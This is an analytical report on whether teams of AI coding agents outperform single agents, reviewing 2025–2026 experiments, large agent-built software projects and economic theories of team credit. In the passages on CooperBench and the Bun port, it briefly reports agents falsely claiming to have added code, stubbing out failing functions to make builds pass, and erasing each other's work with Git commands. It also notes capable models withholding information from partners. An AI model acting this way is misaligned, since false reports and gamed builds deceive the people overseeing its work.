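These figures assume a checker that always identifies a correct answer if the team produces one. If the checker passes every correct answer but also one in five wrong ones, and the team submits a passing answer at random, a team making five attempts succeeds 50% of the time. More attempts cannot raise that above 56%.

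Repeated attempts could greatly lengthen a measured time horizon. For at least one of five independent attempts to succeed half the time, each needs only a 13% chance of success. On the curve calculated earlier for o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes and a slope of 0.86, the model has that chance on tasks of about 17 hours. Five attempts and a perfect checker would therefore multiply the horizon by nine, which equals about 22 months of progress at the 2019–2025 rate. The real gain would be smaller because copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks.

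Researchers can control for extra computation by giving a single agent the whole team's budget, and for extra attempts by running the same number of agents separately and picking the best result. If the team does better than both, its members must have gained something from working together. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* made both comparisons, and its teams of two beat a single agent with the same total hours but not the better of two separate agents.

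Early results in favor of larger teams came mostly from short problems that a model can answer in a single response. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, cite an accuracy of 89% for five agents on HumanEval, a set of small programming exercises. They attribute such gains to voting, which corrects individual errors. On longer tasks, each step depends on earlier ones, so a mistake can spoil later steps before the agents vote.

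### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team. Anthropic withdrew one model before the researchers ran the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture. A revised version of their paper appeared in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

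The table describes each architecture. A turn is one round of reasoning and response by an agent.

| Architecture | How it works | Average success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | Three agents debate their answers over three rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 |
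| Centralized | A lead agent assigns work to three others, then checks and combines it, for up to five rounds | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs the others, who can also exchange some messages directly | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, teams did about as well as single agents or worse, but the results varied widely between benchmarks. The last two columns of the next table give the best and worst of the four teams on each benchmark.

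| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |
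| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's on Finance-Agent to 70.0% worse on PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the tasks divide. On a financial question, one agent can read the news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

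A sensible manager would have given the PlanCraft task to one agent, so the losses on it measure how much performance falls when a team is forced to split work that does not divide. Straub and colleagues imposed a similar constraint when they made pairs of people classify every photograph together. The independent teams did worst, probably partly because of how their outputs were combined. Joining three sets of moves in a game produces nothing useful, although joining three drafts of a financial answer can.

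Combining drafts may also explain much of the gain on Finance-Agent. Independent teams scored about 20 percentage points higher than single agents, and centralized teams scored 28 points higher. Independent teams therefore achieved about 70% of the largest gain without any communication. The benchmark grades answers against an expert's list of criteria, so three separate searches may cover more of the list than one.

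It is unclear how much computation the single agents and the teams used, because Kim and colleagues' figures conflict. They report that they matched the total number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they also report that single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token as centralized teams, even though both succeeded on about 46% of tasks. That would mean the centralized teams used about three times as many tokens. By the same calculation, hybrid teams would have used almost five times as many as single agents. If the teams did use more computation, their losses are stronger evidence against them than they appear, and part of their gain on financial questions may be due to the extra computation.

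Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models in 13 teams on BrowseComp-Plus. Mixed centralized teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, and mixed decentralized teams scored 2 points higher. These results give little support to the idea that varied agents do better, but mixing models of different strength is a poor way to test it. A better test would combine equally strong models that make different mistakes.

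### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation with 19 predictors to all 260 results. Two of its terms contain the number of agents and determine where they put the threshold:

0.040 × N − 0.236 × N × P

N is based on the logarithm of the number of agents, and P is the accuracy of a single agent. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. By these terms, adding agents helps only when P is below 0.17 (0.040 / 0.236), which corresponds to a single-agent accuracy of about 45%.

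A team should be expected to help less when a single agent already solves most tasks, since it has less room to improve but still has the overhead of coordination. The position of the threshold is much less certain, because the coefficient of 0.040 is not statistically significant (p = 0.487) and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Over that range, the threshold moves from 0.31 standard deviations below the average accuracy to 0.66 above it.

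The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks, so they are not 260 independent pieces of evidence. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value for the term that combines N and P rose from 0.004 to 0.105. They still call the loss of benefit their most robust finding, because the coefficient for single-agent accuracy on its own kept a p-value of 0.004. But that coefficient is positive, so it shows only that all systems tend to do well where single agents do well, not that extra agents help less there.

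Kim and colleagues also report that the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Their published accuracies give 15 correct cases out of 16 if one compares each single agent with the best of the four teams. Each accuracy comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the best of four scores will often beat a low single-agent score by luck. The journal version describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an architecture, not a universal principle.

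The full equation explains 37% of the variation in results that Kim and colleagues held out of the fit (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so measuring how the agents coordinated barely improved the predictions. Twelve of the 19 coefficients are not statistically significant, including those for the number of agents, coordination overhead, message frequency and duplicated work.

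The equation ranks architectures better than it predicts accuracy, and it correctly predicted the best architecture in 87% of held-out cases. For three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash) on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best, but centralized or decentralized teams did best each time.

### Errors and turns

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text that agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks, so a team could not fail 17 times as often. Average success rates imply that independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralized teams 1.01 times as often.

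The smaller ratios still suggest that checking the work helps. For instance, agents in independent teams forgot something established earlier in 24% of cases, compared with 8% in centralized teams. However, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on accuracy in the fitted equation (p = 0.658).

Larger teams also took more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

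where n is the number of agents. It gives 36 turns for four agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four members.

The exponent is a weak basis for that limit. It was fitted to the averages for the five architectures, which had between one and four agents, so it partly reflects how many rounds of discussion each architecture allowed. Three agents took 11 turns when they worked independently and 26 when they debated. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven.

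### Agent count in web development

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested a wider range of team sizes, from 1 to 32 agents. The teams built eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. All the agents ran a version of the Kimi K2 model, and Wu and colleagues kept the task descriptions, role instructions and model settings the same.

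Wu and colleagues measured the tokens used per agent. This number fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose. It was lowest with six agents for a movie-ticket system and with close to eight for the other applications. They describe teams of about eight as the most efficient and attribute the later rise to coordination overhead.

But tokens per agent are a misleading measure of efficiency. Suppose a team of n agents uses 64 + n² thousand tokens to build an application. One agent then uses 65,000 tokens, eight use 128,000 and 16 use 320,000. The team of eight uses the fewest tokens per agent, 16,000, but almost twice as many in total as one agent building the same application. In the real data, total tokens also rose with every increase in team size.

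A larger team could be worth the expense if it finished sooner or built something better, but Wu and colleagues do not report time or quality by number of agents. The figure of eight agents is therefore not evidence of how large a well-staffed team should be. Without completion times, the results also cannot test Brooks's law.

Wu and colleagues then tested a structure based on Brooks's "surgical team", in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists and limits their messages to each other. The results show why comparisons between systems need to match computation. Across five applications, the team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system, but it used four times as many tokens. Against Anthropic's Claude Code, which used about as many tokens as the team in this comparison, it led by only 85.7% to 82.0% and took 34% longer.

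### Pairs of coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests whether two agents can work on the same program without a manager. It has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features that are compatible but usually require changes to the same parts of the code. In the paired version, each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the program, but the two can message each other. A script then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent implements both.

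Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the solo rate. The solo agent also had to get both features working, so that requirement does not explain the difference. The pairs did not lack computation either, because each member could take up to 100 actions.

Messages made conflicting edits less common but did not significantly improve success. Agents often agreed on who would change which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one failure, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later claimed to have done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner could not verify the claim because it could not see the first agent's copy of the code.

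Khatua and colleagues call this loss the "curse of coordination" and contrast it with human teams, but they did not test human pairs under the same conditions. People who could not see each other's code or read each other's assignments might also struggle. The benchmark is good evidence that these models coordinate poorly when they can only exchange messages, but weaker evidence that a team with shared files would lose half its ability. It does not measure speed-up, because the score does not depend on when the agents finish.

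In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent brought another feature, as the benchmark's design suggests, some decline was unavoidable. If each agent independently succeeds 83% of the time, all agents will succeed in 68.6% of cases with two agents, 57% with three and 47% with four. Worse coordination could account for the remaining loss of 10 to 17 percentage points.

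Better models may not solve this by themselves. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, groups of models were told to maximize their joint revenue and lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Some capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the CooperBench researchers think developers will have to train models to collaborate, because better instructions will not be enough.

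### Larger teams on longer tasks

Teams have done better in 2026 experiments on jobs that take hours. In *Agensh* (2026), teams of up to 1,024 agents had six hours to reproduce existing software. A single agent's version of pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Across five programs, going from one agent to 128 raised the average by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 17 for pandoc.

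Every team has the same six hours, but 128 agents have 768 agent-hours of computation and a single agent has six. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of a larger budget, though they do give some evidence of how speed changes with team size. Eight agents first passed 30% of pandoc's tests at the 90-minute checkpoint, 32 agents at 60 minutes and 128 at 30 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents reached the same standard about three times as fast, which is a scaling exponent of roughly 0.4. This figure is approximate because progress is compared only at checkpoints. The task, reproducing an existing program against a set of tests, is also unusually easy to divide.

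*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares cost as well as time. On quinn, a library for network communication, a team running GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.6 after 0.8 hours and $47, and ended at 98.9 after eight hours and $455. A single agent reached 99.0 after 4.3 hours and $60. If the team had stopped at 0.8 hours, it would have come close to the single agent's score in a fifth of the time for slightly less money. But quinn was the hard task on which teams had gained most in an earlier comparison. On two other programs, a compiler and a tool for processing web-page styles, team scores ranged from five points below the single agent's to two points above.

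The gain from adding agents also depends on what they do. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) paired a GPT-5.6 Sol lead with 2 to 16 workers running a cheaper model. When the workers helped with planning, teams with 2 workers improved on the solo agent by 3.2%, and teams with 16 improved on it by 7.1%. When the workers wrote or checked code, results stopped improving after 4 workers. This suggests that the best team size depends on which part of the job needs more workers.

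Research agents are also limited by the computers available for experiments. *AutoScientists* (2026) estimates that nine agents would finish 3.25 times as fast as two, with results of similar quality. Most of this gain came from increasing the team from two agents to four, which cut the number of work cycles from 26 to 10, while increasing it to nine only cut the number to 8. These are projections, because the researchers had to run the agents one after another. They recommend using no more agents than the available computing power can keep busy.

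### Whether the older results still hold

The models behind Kim and colleagues' equation and CooperBench date from 2025 or earlier. Newer results support the general idea that teams help less on tasks that single agents already do well. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) tested three coding agents that could create helpers as they worked. The helpers raised pass rates on long tasks, such as building an entire program, but not on the shorter repairs in SWE-bench Verified.

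These results do not support 45% as a fixed limit. The lead on quinn, for example, came on a task where a single agent eventually scored 99. Teams may reach a given score much sooner even when they cannot improve the final result, and an accuracy threshold does not measure this speedup. As models improve, a benchmark that was once hard enough for teams to help may also become too easy and be replaced by longer tasks.

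It is less clear whether newer models have overcome the coordination problems in CooperBench. Teams with a lead agent largely avoid these problems because one member knows the whole job and assigns the parts. The agents in *Agensh* organized themselves and still did better with more agents, but they also had far more computation than the single agent. Running CooperBench's paired and solo versions with a current model would test this more directly, especially with a third version in which the partners can see each other's code.

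## Reports from large agent projects and workplaces

The controlled experiments on agent teams lasted hours, so for longer work we have to rely on people's accounts of their own projects. Four accounts from 2026 describe agents doing work that would take people months or years.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports on a web browser that agents built at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) explains how agents translated Bun, his widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research post on easily checked software tasks also describes two large software projects of his own, without identifying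 them.

| | C compiler | Web browser | Bun | Greenblatt's projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at peak | About 64 at peak | Not given |
| Elapsed time | Two weeks | One week for the main run | 11 days | Not given |
| Cost of computation | Just under $20,000 | Several million dollars (outside estimate) | About $165,000 | Not given |
| Code produced | 100,000 lines | 1 to 3 million lines, depending on the source | About 1 million lines, from 535,496 lines of Zig | Not given |
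| Human time for the same work | No estimate | 110 person-years, from the amount of code | Three engineers for a year, Sumner's guess | 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, Greenblatt's guess |

The figures for the browser's cost and person-years come from Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026). The company sells software for measuring code quality, and its cost figure is based on someone else's estimate that the agents used 10 to 20 trillion tokens. None of the costs include the time of the people who set up and supervised the agents.

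Carlini and Sumner work for Anthropic and used its models, and Cursor sells coding agents, so all three had a reason to pick projects that would impress people. Still, they are unusually frank about what went wrong, and most of what their reports add to the controlled experiments comes from those passages.

### How the agents divided the work

Carlini's 16 agents had no leader. An agent claimed a job by writing a text file named after the job, and if two agents claimed the same one, Git forced one to choose another. The agent then did the work, merged it with everyone else's and deleted the file. Each new session began with no memory of earlier ones, apart from the notes agents had left with the code.

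The 16 agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, so the average session lasted less than three hours. They therefore built the compiler in many short stints with handovers between them. The decomposed horizon is based on the same arrangement, but with people instead of AI agents.

A similar scheme failed at Cursor, where Lin's agents chose their own jobs and recorded them in a shared file that only one agent could edit at a time. They held on to the file for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents did only as much work as one to three agents would. Under Amdahl's law, a speed-up of three from 20 agents means that about 30% of the work happens one agent at a time, and that adding more agents could never raise the speed-up above 3.4. Carlini's agents may have avoided this because each job had its own file. Lin's agents also kept to small, safe changes, so none of them took on the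 hard problems.

Lin then tried a hierarchy. In the final version, a planning agent divides the project and hands large parts to other planners, which can divide them again. Each worker takes one job, does it in its own copy of the code, and reports only to the planner that assigned it. Workers do not talk to one another, which removes most of the pairwise communication that Brooks worried about.

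Lin had also included an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but he removed it because it became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers. He also dropped the rule that every change must leave the program free of errors, because one typing mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. After these changes, the system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin told the blogger Simon Willison that most commits did not conflict with anyone else's because the planners had kept the jobs separate (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026).

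Lin reports that the final design scales linearly, measured by the number of tokens its agents process per hour. He does not compare the browsers that different numbers of agents could build in the same time. Sumner split his agents into four groups because the work was going too slowly, but he does not say how much that helped. Unlike the controlled experiments, these projects did not compare different numbers of agents, so they cannot provide a scaling exponent.

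### Why precise specifications and tests help

When people build something new, the parts depend on decisions they make along the way. Two engineers working on different parts have to keep asking each other what those decisions were. A precise specification settles many of these decisions in advance, so agents can work separately and still produce parts that fit together.

Automatic tests help in a different way, by splitting a large project into small, self-contained jobs, as in the earlier example of rewriting a program one failing test at a time. They also show whether a job is finished, because they check the code itself. The pairs of agents in CooperBench had no such check and could not verify each other's claims about code they had not seen.

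Bun had both. The old program served as the specification, because Sumner wanted the new one to behave identically and keep the same structure. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. Fixing some circular dependencies then revealed about 16,000 errors that stopped the new code from compiling.

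Those errors became a list of jobs for 64 agents, working in 16 groups of four. In each group, one agent fixed errors, two looked for faults in the fixes and one applied the corrections, so only 16 agents wrote initial fixes, at an average of 1,000 errors each. The agents then got Bun's commands to run and worked through its tests, which contain more than a million individual checks. The tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they apply equally to the old and new versions. Two days after the first run on Bun's automatic testing system, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

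Carlini's agents on the compiler project made good progress while they had hundreds of independent tests to pass. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they no longer had separate jobs to work on. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 15 of them added nothing.

Carlini got around this with GCC, an established compiler he trusted. His new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and further tests could narrow it down. This let different agents find and fix different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and these took more work to isolate.

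This change left the kernel the same size but let many more agents usefully work on it, a small example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology. A project's critical path therefore depends partly on the team's tools, so two teams could have different team times for the same project. Carlini's solution depended on already having a working compiler, an advantage that a team building something new would lack.

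The specification for the browser was the published web standards, which do not rank features by importance. When Lin told the agents to implement the standards, they spent time on features that few websites use. For an early version, they also chose a structure that could not be extended into a full browser, which Lin blames on his instructions. In a later run, the agents broke the program into many self-contained packages. They then spent much less time waiting for code to compile, and the system worked several times as fast.

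Greenblatt's results give a rough idea of how much easy checking helps. Agents did months of useful work on software, but with broadly the same setup they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on an AI research problem. That problem was also easy to check, but other people had already optimized the solution well, so further gains required good ideas about what to try. The comparison involves only three projects and one person's judgment, though the gap is large.

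He thinks AI systems are especially good at replicating existing software, and cites then-unpublished work by METR and Epoch AI on such tasks. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a review of Carlini's compiler in which Chris Lattner, known for the compilers LLVM and Clang, takes a similar view of rewriting and translation. The compiler, the browser and Bun all had existing programs to imitate or official standards to follow, so they are poor guides to how well a large team of agents would do on a project whose goals are still unclear.

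### Human help and remaining faults

In METR's tests, an AI system works alone from start to finish, but Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching his agents and changing their instructions. About two minutes after the agents started on the full set of files, they began using Git commands that hid or erased one another's unfinished work, so he banned those commands. When he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He stopped this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

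Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that blocked such changes. Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance, some of which he reused between projects. He later had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going. He suspects 15 minutes of advice a day would have helped a lot, because many of the mistakes were obvious to someone who barely knew the project.

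Nobody could steer the browser's agents during a run. Lin could only stop them, revise the instructions and start again. He fairly describes the final run as autonomous, but its instructions and team structure were based on what he had learned from earlier failures.

It is hard to say whether the agents succeeded, because in METR's terms a run counts as a success only if the result passes a threshold set beforehand, and these projects had none. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel and passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used. But it relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and even with every optimization turned on, the programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limitations and largely failed.

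The browser caused a public dispute. Two days after Cursor announced it, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. The blogger went back through the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. A week later, Willison published his interview with Lin, who had shown him the browser loading pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. The pages were usable but slow, and JavaScript did not work because an agent had turned it off.

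Both accounts can be right. Lin chose to tolerate small errors as long as agents soon fixed them, and he acknowledges that a release needs a final round of repairs. Cursor apparently announced the browser before anyone had made those repairs. An outsider who tests a project at an arbitrary moment might therefore record a failure even if the developer, who can choose when to test, records a success.

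Bun has the best evidence of success. It passed its whole test suite on six platforms before Sumner merged it, and Anthropic has used it in Claude Code, its coding tool, since 17 June. Willison (2026) supports the account of Anthropic's use, having found the unreleased Bun's version number in his copy of Claude Code. The tests still missed at least 19 new faults. In one, a line of code both performed a step and checked its result. Rust leaves such checks out of finished programs, so the step disappeared too, and a feature that worked during development broke for users.

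### Where the human times come from

Nobody measured how long people would take to do any of these projects. Carlini says only that $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew Bun thoroughly would have needed about a year for the port. His guess is informed, since he wrote the original version of Bun alone in a year, but he made it after the port had succeeded. He also says that the Bun team would never have spent a year on the port, so it would not have been done by hand.

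Three engineers each working 167 hours a month for a year put in about 6,000 person-hours, with a team time of about 2,000 hours. The solo time could be anywhere between those figures, or outside them if the three have different skills. The two possible figures for Bun's length differ by about 1.6 doublings.

The agents' elapsed time is also uncertain, because it depends on when the port counts as finished. Sumner's figure of a year for a human team is 33 times as long as the 11 days between the start of the port and his merging of the new code. Anthropic began to ship the code 45 days after the port began, which reduces the ratio to eight. The new version was still a preview for other users on 8 July. Sumner doesn't say whether his year includes this later work.

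Greenblatt's figure of 3 to 12 months describes partial progress. He thinks each of his projects would take 3 to 30 person-years to complete, so the agents did between 1% and a third of the work. One project produced a program that matched or came close to a commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features in others. These results show that agents can keep doing useful work for a long time, but not that they can complete tasks lasting 3 to 12 months, let alone several years.

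Software Improvement Group used a more mechanical method for the browser, dividing the amount of code by the average productivity of Rust programmers to get 110 person-years. For a little over 3 million lines, that is about 27,000 lines per person-year. The method assumes that people would have needed as much code as the agents wrote.

A smaller browser gives good reason to doubt this. After criticizing Cursor, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent to build it. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, tried it on his own website and found everything in the right place except for a missing image. It has 20,000 lines of code, or nine person-months of work at the same productivity figure. The two browsers have different features, and a person steered the smaller one, so this doesn't test one agent against 2,000. But Cursor's browser has 150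 times as much code, and the human time needed to build a basic browser probably doesn't vary that much.

Estimating human time from code has the same flaw as measuring a project in person-hours, because a project looks longer when agents write more code than it needs. The company's other findings suggest that much of the browser's code had little value. It rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance, among the worst 5% of systems it sees, and estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built program.

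Publication is also selective, because people are less likely to write about failed projects. Estimating a 50% horizon requires knowing how often an AI system fails. If a company tried ten projects of this size and described only the two that worked, readers would see only successes, even though the true success rate was 20%. Carlini's account is more useful than most here because he gave the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. This is decent evidence of progress between models, though it is only one project.

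### Faster developers and the wait for review

AI may speed up an organization less than it speeds up the organization's individual members. He et al. (July 2026) found that pull requests per developer had reached 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that somebody normally reviews before it becomes part of the program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

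Amdahl's reasoning suggests what such a gap could mean. Suppose that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else about a release unchanged. If releases then come 1.3 times as fast, coding must have taken about 36% of the time per release before the speedup. Even instant coding would raise the number of releases by only 56%. These figures are illustrative because 180% is the top of a range and more activity need not mean faster coding. An AI system might split the same work into more commits, for example, or developers might put more into each release.

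AI coding tools can make some parts of the process slower, including human review. Suppose ten developers each submit five pull requests a week, and each request takes an hour to review. The team spends 50 hours a week on reviews, or five hours per person. If submissions rise to 2.09 times that level, reviews require about 105 hours, or more than ten per person. If the team still spends only 50 hours, it approves 50 requests a week, as before, and the backlog grows by about 55 a week. Until the team changes how it reviews, speeding up the developers further would only add to the backlog.

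Lin had the same problem with the agent that had to check everything, and solved it by accepting some errors. Sumner could not have reviewed the Bun port in the ordinary way, because it added 1,009,272 lines, which would take one person a full working year to read at 500 lines an hour. He gave most of the reviewing to agents that saw only the changes and were told to assume the changes were wrong. He then checked that these agents were catching real discrepancies, and read a lot of the code himself beside the original.

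This worked for Bun largely because the original program and its tests defined what counted as correct. For a new product, a reviewer also has to judge whether a change is a good idea, and tests help little with that. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

Review, testing, decisions about what to build, and fixed release dates could each explain why releases rose less than pull requests, so the two increases don't show that review is what holds companies back. To separate these causes, researchers would need to record when each change was written, submitted, approved and released. If review is the main constraint, most of the added delay should fall between submission and approval.

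## Dividing a joint result among members

Timestamps can show where a project was delayed, but not how much credit each member deserves for the finished work. *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, gives the example of two men who lift heavy cargo into trucks together. The weight they load in a day measures the pair's output but not each man's contribution, because neither could have lifted those loads alone.

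If the men carried separate boxes, each man's contribution would be the number he carried, and the group's output would be the sum. When contributions interact, the value of one person's work depends on what the others do.

### Pay and effort in teams

Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, studied how to pay team members when each chooses how hard to work and others can observe only the team's total output. If the members always share out exactly what they produce, no way of dividing it will lead them all to work as hard as would be best for the team. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Holmstrom's main theorem, gives a full proof.

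Suppose two people split their earnings equally, and an extra hour by either one earns $40. The one who works it keeps only $20, so neither will work an extra hour that feels like a $30 sacrifice, even though the pair would be $10 better off.

Unequal shares don't solve the problem. To deter slacking, the team must cut a slacker's pay by at least what the slacker gained. Since nobody knows who slacked, it has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each member. When everyone is working the ideal amount, a small reduction in one person's effort reduces the team's output by about as much as that person gains. In a team of five, total pay would therefore have to fall by about five times the lost output, but it can fall only by the lost output.

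The team can avoid this problem if it no longer has to pay out everything it earns. In Border's example, each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the target, and nobody gets anything if it falls short. Holmstrom concludes that firms with a separate owner have an advantage over partnerships, because the owner can administer such a scheme. Alchian and Demsetz had proposed instead that the owner watches what each worker does and keeps whatever is left after paying the workers.

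AI agents may have no reason to slack off, and their developers can read their messages. But a benchmark that records only whether the team succeeded shows little about what each agent contributed, just as the total weight of the cargo shows little about how much work each man did.

### Three ways to divide a success rate

Suppose a team of three agents succeeds on 80% of its tasks. A and B write programs, while C reviews them and can do nothing alone. A researcher runs every possible team on the same tasks and gets these success rates:

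| A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

One measure of an agent's contribution is how well it does alone. Another is how much the full team loses without it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a third in 1953, which is the average amount a member adds over every order in which the team could assemble. For member i of a team of n, the Shapley value is

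φ(i) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't contain i, including the empty group. Here s is the number of members in S, and v is a group's success rate. The first bracket is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

C joins first in a third of the orders and adds nothing. In another third it joins second and adds 0.3, whether A or B is already there. In the rest it joins last and adds 0.4. Its average over all the orders is therefore 0.233, and the same calculation gives A and B 0.283 each.

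| Measure | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Loss on removal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.233 | 0.8 |

C ranks last by the Shapley value but first by the loss on removal. The removal losses add up to more than the team's success rate of 0.8, because a success that needs more than one member counts as a loss for each of them. The solo rates add up to only half the team's rate.

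A developer deciding whether to drop C should use the loss on removal, since the success rate would fall by 0.4. C's Shapley value is only 0.233, so using it as a forecast would understate the fall. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit because the shares always add up to the team's result, interchangeable members get equal shares, and a member who never makes a difference gets nothing.

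However, it gives every joining order equal weight, including the two in which the reviewer joins before there is anything to review. Without those two orders, C's share rises to 0.35, and A and B get 0.225 each. The shares still add up to 0.8, but C's is now the largest instead of the smallest, with no change in the data. Which orders to count is a judgment about how the team works, so anyone who reports Shapley shares should explain it.

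### People who work in several teams

Researchers can rarely observe every possible team, but they can observe the same person with different colleagues. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) tested 255 people individually on memory, pattern recognition and finding the maximum of an unknown function. They then randomly assigned them to 343 groups of three, with each person in up to four groups.

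Weidmann and Deming first predicted each group's score from its members' individual scores. They then subtracted the prediction from the group's actual score and averaged these differences over all the groups a person had joined. They call someone whose groups consistently beat their predictions a "team player". If each person had joined only one group, the researchers could not have told whether a good result was due to that person or to the particular combination of people.

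A person one standard deviation better by this measure raised the group's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% as much as individual skill at the task did. Good team players tended to score higher on a test of recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes, though the correlation was weak (0.16), and IQ did not predict who was a good team player.

The evidence that some people are better team players is reasonable (p = 0.026), but four groups are too few to identify them reliably, and Weidmann and Deming call the individual estimates noisy. They also tested whether groups with better team players did better on a code-breaking task they had not used to calculate the scores. In the analysis they had planned, the relationship was positive but could have been due to chance (p = 0.185). It was clearer when they compared groups with and without at least one very good team player (p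 = 0.041), but they had not planned that comparison.

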